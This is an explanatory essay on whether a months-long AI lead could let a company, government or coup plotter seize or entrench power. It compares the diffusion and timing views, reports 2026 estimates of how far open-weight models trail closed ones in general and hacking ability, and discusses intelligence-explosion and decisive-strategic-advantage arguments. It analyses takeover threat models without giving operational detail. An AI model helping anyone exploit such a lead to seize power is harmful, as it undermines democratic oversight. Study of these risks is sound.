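# Whether an AI lead of a few months is enough to seize or entrench power

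## The question, its terms and the two main answers

Companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence seldom have the best system to themselves for long. Rivals work out how they did it, and within months something comparable is on sale or free to download. People who study the politics of AI disagree about how much can happen in those months. The question is what a company or government could do with an AI system that nobody else will have for another four months, and that others could not undo once they caught up.

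A lead of a few months is realistic. In *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, the writer Ramez Naam put the best freely downloadable models perhaps three months behind the best proprietary ones as of March 2026. Some people find such figures reassuring, since an advantage that lasts only months seems too brief to establish a dictatorship. Others reply that many governments have fallen in less than three months.

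### Leads, gaps and the two clocks

A *lead* is the time between one actor gaining an AI capability and a specific follower gaining it. It depends on the follower because the same laboratory may be weeks ahead of its closest competitor and years ahead of a foreign army.

A *capability gap* is how much better the leader's AI is at a given moment, and it is easy to mistake for a lead. The law professor Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that American advantages over China erode within months, citing a public chatbot leaderboard on which the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Those percentages measure a gap, and converting them into months requires knowing how fast AI is improving. The faster it improves, the larger the gap that a given lead produces. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can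 still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, used this point to argue that short leads are a reason for worry.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a capability from the actor that first has it to others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a laboratory with few chips to get more out of them: it can invent better algorithms and improve its data faster than richer rivals do, copy those rivals' innovations, or use *distillation*, which means training its model on the outputs of theirs so that it acquires some of their abilities. According to Epoch AI, only the first has a real chance of putting the laboratory in front, and the other two mainly help it catch up. Abiri adds channels that no laboratory fully controls, including researchers who change jobs, security breaches and leaks. Some developers also release *open-weight models*, whose parameters (the learned numbers that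 determine a model's behaviour) can be downloaded, run and modified by anyone with the hardware.

*Catch-up time* is how long a follower needs to match a given capability, counted from the day the leader first had it. It depends partly on what the leader does next. The economist Li Gan (Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*) models a follower whose speed is *a* + *δG*, where *a* is its own research, *G* is the capability gap and *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts with a gap of *G*₀, the follower draws level after

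T = (1/*δ*) · ln(1 + *δG*₀/*a*) months.

As the gap shrinks there is less left to copy, and the follower slows towards the pace of its own research. Gan's main example has a follower six months behind that would need twelve months to catch a leader standing still. Had the leader pressed on, a follower keeping pace would have reached the same level after six. Both numbers are assumptions borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan infers from them that diffusion supplies about 81% of the follower's initial progress. The exact percentage deserves little weight. The mechanism is more interesting: a follower that lives by copying can look closer than it is. (Gan reserves the phrase "catch-up time" for the case of the halted leader.)

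The other clock measures *exploitation time*, which is how long the leader needs to turn a capability into a lasting political, military or economic result. The nearest existing idea is "breakout time", defined in Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* as how long an actor would need to control a superintelligent AI in order to prevail. Pimpale asks whether a rogue employee could prevail with a few hours of access, or a military coup with a few days. Exploitation time is usually longer than breakout time because it runs until the result can sustain itself.

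An AI lead could be used to seize power or to entrench it. *Seizing power* means gaining control of a state, or of rival states, that one did not control before. *Entrenching power* means making control hard to remove, including after the advantage that produced it has gone. An officer who takes a capital with AI-guided drones has seized power, but he has entrenched it only if he is still hard to remove once every garrison has the same drones. A sitting government already controls its own state, so it might use a lead only to make itself harder to vote out.

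Power within a state also differs from power over other states. A would-be autocrat has to overcome judges, officials, officers and the public, few of whom run an AI programme, whereas other states can resist with armies and, in some cases, nuclear weapons.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Much of the debate has focused on the most extreme of these aims. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether a single AI project might dictate the future, and coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* for the position it would need. Sotala, in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, quotes the definition as a superiority, in technology and other respects, great enough "to achieve complete world domination". According to Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom thought a project would gain this advantage if the gap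 between its capability and that of other projects became big enough. A faster takeoff (the climb from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it) would widen the gap, and the diffusion of ideas would also affect it.

This is a very high bar. In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that being much more powerful than an opponent falls well short of it. The United States was by every measure stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but in Mateusz's judgement it failed in all three. The bar is even harder to meet between nuclear powers. Pimpale notes that deterrence works because the victim of a first strike can still hit back, so a decisive advantage has to remove the ability to retaliate, the will to do so, or the harm that retaliation does. Even a power that could destroy every rival might not qualify, as the EA Forum's *Decisive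 strategic advantage* entry observes that domination may also require safety from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

A coup does not require a decisive strategic advantage. A general who controls one country's capital, ministries and broadcasters rules that country, even if a dozen foreign armies could defeat him, as long as they don't intervene. A good argument that no one can achieve a decisive strategic advantage may therefore not show that an AI-assisted coup is unlikely.

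Pimpale proposes a more usable definition. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can unilaterally stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues developing, and if it plausibly has the political will to do so. The early Cold War shows why political will matters. Only the United States had usable atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and senior officers urged a preventive war, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. The ability to stop others matters more here because it makes entrenchment part of the definition. An actor that can halt its rivals' progress can make a four-month lead permanent.

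### The diffusion view

According to the diffusion view, imitators catch up before a leader can build much on its lead, so the concentration of AI becomes politically dangerous only if diffusion slows.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued in a guest passage of Grace's summary that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a wartime coalition. A small group with a secret does research more slowly than everybody else combined, unless the secret is worth more than the difference in size. The group also has a reason to sell, since a technology is more useful the more widely people deploy it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One commenter objected that the team would only need to overpower the world's armies, not out-produce the whole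 world. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold rise would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start plundering everyone else. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they took the world by surprise.

Later writers have applied the argument to the actual AI industry. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, posted that leading models were clustering around similar performance and that companies kept leapfrogging one another, which he thought should be impossible if one of them had achieved a rapid takeoff. He concluded that having several strong private companies makes it harder for corporate and state power to merge into a system of censorship and control, but he also wrote that there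 was "no guarantee that this continues". The economist Tyler Cowen endorsed the post on his blog (Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025)), and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) interpreted it to mean that competing models were diffusing power. Naam goes further, arguing that no company has shown that it can turn a lead into faster progress. By his count, the lead in model capability changed hands 14 times in a year among four companies.

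There are reasons to expect the pattern to last. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and deploys its model at scale, which lets the others reverse-engineer and distil it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it, and that well-resourced rivals who can steal a model's parameters may always catch up. They also doubt that any single step in capability would give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival one step behind.

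If all this is right, the danger comes from people who would interrupt it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) accepts that advanced AI could help people build weapons, but fears that restricting access in the name of safety will let a few private companies decide who may work at the frontier.

The evidence for the diffusion view is mostly about how long competitors take to catch up. It is good evidence on that question, though Sacks and Naam rely on models that companies have released, and what a company can do with a model before releasing it is a separate question. The view also requires a reason to think that nothing irreversible can happen before competitors catch up, which its proponents give less often.

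### The timing view

People who hold the timing view can accept everything above about imitation. They argue that if exploitation time is shorter than the time left before followers catch up, even rapid diffusion comes too late to stop the leader from exploiting its lead.

The best-known statement comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his claim that, in a rapid intelligence explosion, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", since months might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Aschenbrenner illustrated the effect of such a gap with the Gulf War (*The Free World Must Prevail*, in *Situational Awareness*). The American-led coalition, with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and no clear advantage in numbers, destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. The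 example shows that a large enough gap can make fighting very short, but the coalition had already built its weapons. An actor whose advantage is in software would still need time to build the hardware.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a more guarded claim about states in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He wrote that if export controls kept China from acquiring millions of advanced chips, the United States and its allies might for a while be alone in having very powerful AI. He said it was unclear whether this would last, but it was possible that, because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

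Scott Alexander compared the lag of open models with the length of an intelligence explosion in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, his Astral Codex Ten post about a forecasting scenario he helped write. He reasoned that open models trailed the leaders by a year or two, and that the scenario's intelligence explosion also took a year or two. By the time the leaders' systems passed human level, the open models would be only somewhat better than the best of 2025, and too weak to check anyone. His estimate of the lag is now out of date. With a lag of three months, the explosion would have to be several times faster for the same conclusion to follow. The form of his argument still holds, though, and so does his remark that whoever gets superintelligence first has a strong reason to use it right away, because waiting means losing the advantage.

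All three writers have extremely capable AI in mind, but doubting that such systems are near is not enough reason to dismiss the timing view. Sotala argues that where attack is easier than defence, a relatively small edge in one crucial skill might be enough, without a sudden leap to superintelligence. A more modest aim, such as control of a single government, presumably requires a smaller edge.

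Abiri, who is highly confident that leads are short, concedes that whether a temporary advantage is worth racing for depends "entirely on what that temporary advantage delivers". The race might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, but he doubts it would.

### Comparing the clocks

The two views can therefore be combined into one test. A lead is enough for a given aim if the leader can use it to achieve that aim before rivals catch up, and if the result outlasts the lead.

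Both conditions matter. Suppose that a government with a four-month lead tries to win a war by mass-producing robots. Alexander compares this to Willow Run, the Ford plant that was producing a bomber an hour three years after the American government first asked for it. In *AI 2027*, superintelligent planners manage a similar industrial conversion in one year, which Alexander himself finds hard to believe. Even that would take three times as long as the lead lasts. Suppose instead that the government spends a week reading a rival's secret correspondence. The operation fits easily into four months, but the rival can change its codes, and any lasting gain depends on what the government did with what it learned.

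Gan's model includes a case in which a temporary lead does not determine which country finishes first. Two countries agree to pause AI development for 36 months, but the follower cheats from the first day while the leader waits. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen systems. After the pause, however, the leader develops AI faster and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. If finishing first is all that matters, the follower gained nothing from its temporary lead. The lead has value only if the follower can use it while ahead.

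A leader can also count on no more than the catch-up time, and will often have less. A leader with four months loses six weeks of them if it takes that long to recognise what it has or to agree on what to do with it. Rivals can also act before they catch up, because a state can sabotage the leading project with inferior AI. Pimpale cites the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, that states which believe in decisive strategic advantage have a strong incentive to do so, by cyberattack or even by bombing.

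Finally, which follower matters depends on the leader's aim. For a company that wants to dominate a market, it is the next-best laboratory, and published comparisons between models are close to the right measure of the company's lead. For a government that wants to coerce another, it is the rival state, whose armed forces must adopt a new capability before it protects them. In a coup, it is the leader's domestic opponents. A free model three months behind the frontier may do little for a parliament that lacks computers to run it and soldiers to act on its advice, while a rival ministry with access to the leader's own system may need no time to catch up. For an attacker who breaks into computer networks, it is the people who defend them. They catch up once they have closed the holes the attacker is using, even if they have not built an equally good AI, and the leader can speed this up by lending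 them its model first.

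## How long AI leads last and how capability spreads

Researchers have measured the general public's lag behind the leading AI developers better than any other follower's. The capability available to everyone is roughly that of the best open-weight model. Several groups estimate how far that model trails the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service. Their 2026 estimates range from about two months to about seven.

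### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since the start of the year. It measured the lag for each day by finding the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap in score was 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11), about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

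"Not clearly better" is a generous standard, because Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as level if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The choice of rule makes this much difference because the scores are close together and imprecise. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scored 151.6, but the uncertainty on each score spans about ten points.

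In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at 3.5 months, rounded down to three in its headline. This is weak evidence that the lag has since widened, because the interval around the older figure ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months and the method was different. It measured how long each level of performance took to pass from closed models to open ones. The lag also varied a good deal. Open models needed about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

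The most recent estimate is *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. For each open model, he found the date when a publicly available closed model first equalled its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, then counted the days since. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model on 3 December, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, though its score had not changed, because the gap grows each day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so an organisation that refuses to run Chinese models is about three months further behind than one that will.

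Skill at hacking seems to spread more slowly. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two leading open models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, breaking cryptography and working out what a compiled program does. Of these tasks, 43 called for at most three years of security experience, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for more than ten. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

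The institute also had the models attack simulated company networks. One of these, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking even when it was released. AISI concluded from both kinds of test that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave the network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also made little effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

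AISI warned against using this result to predict whether open models would repeat the much larger jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, went a long way towards repeating it. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete attacks on its own, about five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview as the first model that could. In October, Alexander Barry of Epoch AI found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research measured a lag of 5.7 months on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six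 months, safety researchers find*. The three groups used different tests and all found a lag of roughly half a year.

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the variation in measured lags is real, because a model can be nearly up to date in one skill and far behind in another. On Raschka's general measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when it came out in July 2026. British and American government testers examined its hacking ability for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trailed by about seven months on a test of working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

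Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones also depend on how the gap is measured. Epoch AI judged Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model when it was released in July 2024, while Raschka put it 71 days behind. SemiAnalysis, averaging four benchmarks, estimated that open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model more than a year older, until that same release. The choice of benchmark matters because once most models get nearly everything right, their scores no longer distinguish them, and a harder benchmark can show a large gap between the same two models.

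Even two indices from one firm can show different gaps between the same models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 on its Intelligence Index when the model went on sale in October 2026. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each got 53. On the firm's Progress Index, which Raschka used because it keeps a common scale over time, Kimi had only just drawn level with Fable 5.1.

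As of late 2026, open models seem to lag the frontier by two to four months in general ability and about six months in hacking. Epoch AI suspects that its estimate for general ability is too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones.

### The nearest closed rival

Several companies share the lead over open models, and each usually has a much smaller lead over its closest competitor. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 narrowly passed it in Epoch AI's scores 23 days later. Google retook the lead on 19 February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro overtook that model two weeks later. The margins were about a point or less, so calling the companies tied would be almost as accurate.

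Near-ties among the top companies are common, but one release can break them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026 Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same newsletter that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. That put Anthropic 8 points above Google's October score, a gap as large as the one between closed and open models in the spring.

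A company acting alone can therefore count on a lead of weeks, because two or three others will soon have something similar and may object to what it is doing. A government that could direct all the leading laboratories on its territory, or a group of companies acting together, would have the longer lead over open models and foreign rivals.

Other followers are slower. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year. A citizen with only a home computer may therefore be several months behind a company that can rent a data centre to run the best open model.

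### Routes by which capability spreads

These lags all result from several routes combined, and none of the studies separates their effects. But the way each route works shows when it can start and how much work it leaves for the follower.

Rivals can start working independently toward the same discovery before the leader has finished. Laboratories with similar chips, similar training and the same published literature tend to try similar ideas, so a rival may be only weeks behind without having copied anything. If this is common, it would explain the near-ties between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, though copying could explain them too. Rivals also learn from news of a success which line of research is worth funding.

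Published research spreads as fast as people can read it, but it covers only what the leader chooses to disclose. Researchers who change employers can bring the rest with them, including knowledge of failed experiments, which papers seldom describe. In both cases the follower still has to use that knowledge to train a model, which takes chips and usually weeks or months.

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model of comparable ability, 130 days later, on 20 January 2025. That lag, which Raschka also gives for R1, gives an idea of how long it can take a competitor to work out the method, train a model and publish it.

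Distillation requires the leader's outputs, so a follower can start once a model goes on sale, but hardly any sooner. It saves the follower much of the work of producing good training examples, but the follower still needs a capable model to train on them, and that model gains only the abilities that appear in the answers collected. Some advantages may not spread through distillation. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull well ahead of open ones by continually training their models on user feedback. A rival with few users would have little such feedback, even if it copied many of the leader's answers.

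Stealing the weights may be the fastest way for capability to spread, because the thief gets the finished model and needs only the hardware to run it. Theft also works on models that the leader has never released. If a rival state stole a model in the week its developer finished training it, a lead that would have lasted four months could end within days. But the thief does not necessarily gain the ability to build the next model, so the lead may open up again.

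Releasing a model's weights openly gives everyone the same finished model at once. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights twelve days later. A developer cannot reverse such a release because, as AISI points out, people can keep their copies, share them and remove the safeguards. If a model is closed, its owner can still withdraw it from customers after months on sale.

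A leader that keeps its best model to itself prevents the model's capabilities from spreading through distillation or open release. Rivals can still steal the model, hire the leader's staff or rediscover its methods, but they can't learn from seeing what the model can do. This makes it important to know how much stronger unreleased models are than released ones.

### What public comparisons miss

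Published lags are measured from a model's release, but its developer can use it earlier. For the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, and that many employees doubt these can be released safely. The sources are anonymous, and the article gives no figure in months. Still, there is public evidence that developers can use powerful models before releasing them. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

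The correction can go either way, because followers also have models they have not released. Suppose that a follower's public model matches the leader's *L* months after the leader's release, and that the leader and the follower had used their models internally for *h*₁ and *h*₂ months before releasing them. The real lead was then

*L* + *h*₁ − *h*₂ months.

If the public lag is four months, and the leader uses its model internally for three months and the follower for one, the lead is six months. For people who have to wait for the follower to publish its model, such as a parliament or an opposition party, *h*₂ is zero and the lead is seven months. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a small example of this difference. On Raschka's measure, Moonshot had matched Fable 5.1 within 52 days, since it was selling access by then, but everyone else had to wait 64 days for the weights.

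According to Mills, people inside and outside the companies are debating whether future frontier models should stay internal for good. If that happened, the published figures on the lag would be misleading, because open models would soon match the last closed model on sale and the measured lag would fall to zero while the real lead kept growing.

Followers also cannot respond to a model they have never heard of. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public benchmark results, and its database lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, for example, as unreleased and without a score. Outsiders have learned about other internal models from what those models did, as with the Riemann proof. Mills also traces an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to unreleased models. Unlike Anthropic, which had every reason to announce a famous proof, a group planning to use its model against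 a government would have every reason to keep quiet. The people it meant to overpower would then lose part of their catch-up time before they knew they were behind.

A third problem is that a model can match another's benchmark score and still be less reliable over a long task. GLM-5.2 equalled Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks. On the simulated network, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 only as far as step 11 of 32 and then stalled, which is why its lag there was nearly seven months instead of four. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Small differences in reliability add up over many steps. With no chance to retry, a model that succeeds at each step 98% of the time completes 32 steps in a row about 52% of the time, while one that succeeds 95% of the time does so about 19% of the time. A coup or a military campaign has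 far more than 32 steps, so a follower that looks level on short tests could still be months away from matching the leader at either.

A follower that obtains a leading model still needs chips to run it at scale. With the same weights and a tenth of the hardware, it can run about a tenth as many copies. It may also get less out of each copy, because models often do better when they can use more computation on a problem. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a human 3.1 hours when limited to two million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and 10.5 hours when limited to ten million. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

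Cheaper models make up for some of this. At list prices, one full attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. That might close the gap on a task where one success in 70 is enough. But V4-Pro did not get as far into the network as older closed models, and repeated attempts do not help with a step that a model cannot do at all.

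## How faster AI progress widens the gap behind a fixed lead

A follower four months behind has AI about as good as the leader's was four months ago. The two have nearly the same tools when progress is slow, but if it is very fast, a four-month gap could be as large as a gap of several years is now.

### From months to a capability gap

A common measure of AI progress is *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Training compute alone doesn't show how good a model is, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. A developer that keeps the same chips but learns to train four times as efficiently has quadrupled its effective compute.

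If effective compute doubles every *d* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, then

gap = 2^(*L*/*d*).

The exponent is the number of doublings the leader has completed since it was at the follower's current level. A four-month lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 1.6 if a doubling takes six months, 4 if it takes two months, and 16 if it takes one. The table applies the formula to lead lengths seen in 2026, from two weeks between the top companies to seven months between closed and open models in hacking.

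| Lead | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 2 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 months | 1.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 months | 1.6 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 months | 2.2 | 11 | 128 |

A rival two weeks behind stays close at all these speeds. Speed matters much more to followers already several months behind, such as anyone who depends on open-weight models.

A sixteenfold gap in effective compute means that the follower, using its present methods, would need sixteen times the computing power to train an equal model. The gap does not make the leader's AI sixteen times better at any particular task. It could decide a contest in which one AI looks for flaws in software and another tries to fix them first. It may matter little where the weaker model is already good enough for the job, or where the outcome depends on whether soldiers obey an order. Effective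 compute also does not measure how many copies of a model each side can run.

### The software intelligence explosion

The one-month and two-month doubling times are illustrations. The most likely way to reach them is a *software intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI improves AI software, which speeds up further improvements, without needing more chips.

Suppose AI systems do all the research at a laboratory. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research in a month. The next doubling will be harder, because the researchers have already used the easiest ideas. If each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, the doubling time keeps shrinking, but if it takes more than twice as much, progress slows down. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, looked at how much past research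 effort had improved algorithms and concluded that the feedback could be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

They considered two other obstacles: training a system from scratch takes months, and testing a new algorithm often takes a lot of computing power. They still thought a runaway loop was possible, partly because better algorithms also reduce the computing power needed for training runs and experiments.

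If the doubling time is changing, the gap depends on how many doublings the leader has completed during its lead. A leader whose last three doublings took two months, five weeks and three weeks is eight times ahead of a follower about four months behind. Calculating the gap from only the latest doubling time, three weeks, would put the leader about 47 times ahead, which it has not reached yet.

### Kokotajlo's argument from the industrial era

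Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that a short lead could be decisive even if AI progress sped up gradually. He started from Paul Christiano's forecast of a future "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", which many people thought was too gradual for any project to get far enough ahead to dominate. Kokotajlo saw at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

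He began with military history, claiming that several times in the last 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the whole world of 1910. No country got 30 years ahead of all the others, but one that did could have taken over.

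If progress is 10 times faster than in the industrial era, three years contain as much of it as 30 years did then. If it is 100 times faster, 0.3 years, or less than four months, is enough. At the top of Christiano's range, leads like those of 2026 would be long enough to contain that much progress.

Kokotajlo gave three reasons why one project could stay that far ahead. It would not need to out-research the rest of the world, because it could use everyone else's published discoveries as well as its own secret ones. He also expected leaks and spying to increase far less than 10 to 100 times, because they would still depend on humans and human institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Finally, the project would not have to sell its discoveries to survive, because investors had already supported companies such as DeepMind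 for years without a profit.

One reader objected that an advantage depends on the surrounding economy. The Germany of 1939 relied on trade and supplies that did not exist in 1910. Tsarist Russia could not have supplied what the Soviet Union later did, and the industry of 1910 could not have produced enough fuel and steel of the right quality, so the tanks might have run out of petrol. Kokotajlo first answered that Germany would have conquered western Europe before its economy collapsed, or reorganised its industry within a year or two, but later accepted that the reader might be right.

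The objection matters less for AI while it remains software, because a better model usually runs on chips its owner already has, and an attack over the internet uses existing networks. It matters a great deal if the plan is to turn the model's ideas into weapons, because the leader has no head start in factories, materials or trained crews.

### The flaw Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself. His *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA means decisive strategic advantage) first restated the argument more carefully. A 30-year lead was often not enough for conquest before the industrial era, but plausibly was enough during and after it. That suggests the required lead shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up, to between 0.3 and 3 years in the future Christiano described. Technology projects often have leads of that length today. If an AI project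 had such a lead when the acceleration began, and kept it for a few years, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Kokotajlo wrongly assumed that the project could keep its lead. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with one measured in time. If everyone starts to innovate ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

He illustrated this with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. This is what happens if each project relies only on its own discoveries. Public research is like a strong wind behind both cars. If the wind provides 90% of the acceleration, the distance grows only slightly while both cars speed up a lot, so the time between them falls sharply.

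In the formula, *L* then shrinks along with *d*. If progress becomes six times faster and a four-month lead falls to 20 days, the gap stays at 1.6 times. The sixteenfold gap in the table appears only if the follower remains four months behind while progress speeds up.

Kokotajlo withdrew the original argument but still believed that a 30-year lead would have been decisive in the industrial era. He came to think that leads shorten automatically when general progress speeds up and the leader produces only a small part of it. Keeping a three-year lead through the acceleration would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. A commenter suggested that the main claim had survived. Kokotajlo agreed that a gradual takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage, but said the corrected argument led to nearly the opposite conclusion if many projects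 shared in the progress.

He thought the outcome would be different if research were concentrated, because a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead for a decisive advantage. He also thought such an advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, because spying and leaks would not speed up as much as AI. By then, though, he was less interested in world domination than in points of no return, after which people could no longer prevent a bad outcome.

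### Christiano on the runners-up

Christiano expected the runners-up to have AI almost as good as the leader's throughout. He argued that a company that keeps its technology to itself gives up income it could spend on more research and chips, and in a fast-growing economy it would soon be poor compared with competitors who sell. He also doubted that one project could own more computing power than all the others combined. That would take a large part of the world's spending, and a project that size would be more like a coalition of states.

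Kokotajlo replied that a government could tax the whole AI economy to pay for a secret project. Another reader pointed out that a company could sell access to its AI without revealing how it works. The leading laboratories now do this, so they can earn money and keep some of their secrets, although customers can distil a model by training their own on its answers.

According to Kokotajlo's review, Christiano agreed that it "wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" and that such a power might eventually win a war easily. He expected this to take less time as technological progress accelerated. His doubts were about companies. Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones, and that he was imagining a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some underhand methods, rather than by fighting it.

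### Whether followers speed up too

Faster AI progress widens the gap behind a fixed lead only if it doesn't also help followers catch up faster. There are good reasons to expect that it will. Followers can use their own AI to reproduce published results, study the leader's products and write the code for a similar system. AI can also help them spy on the leader.

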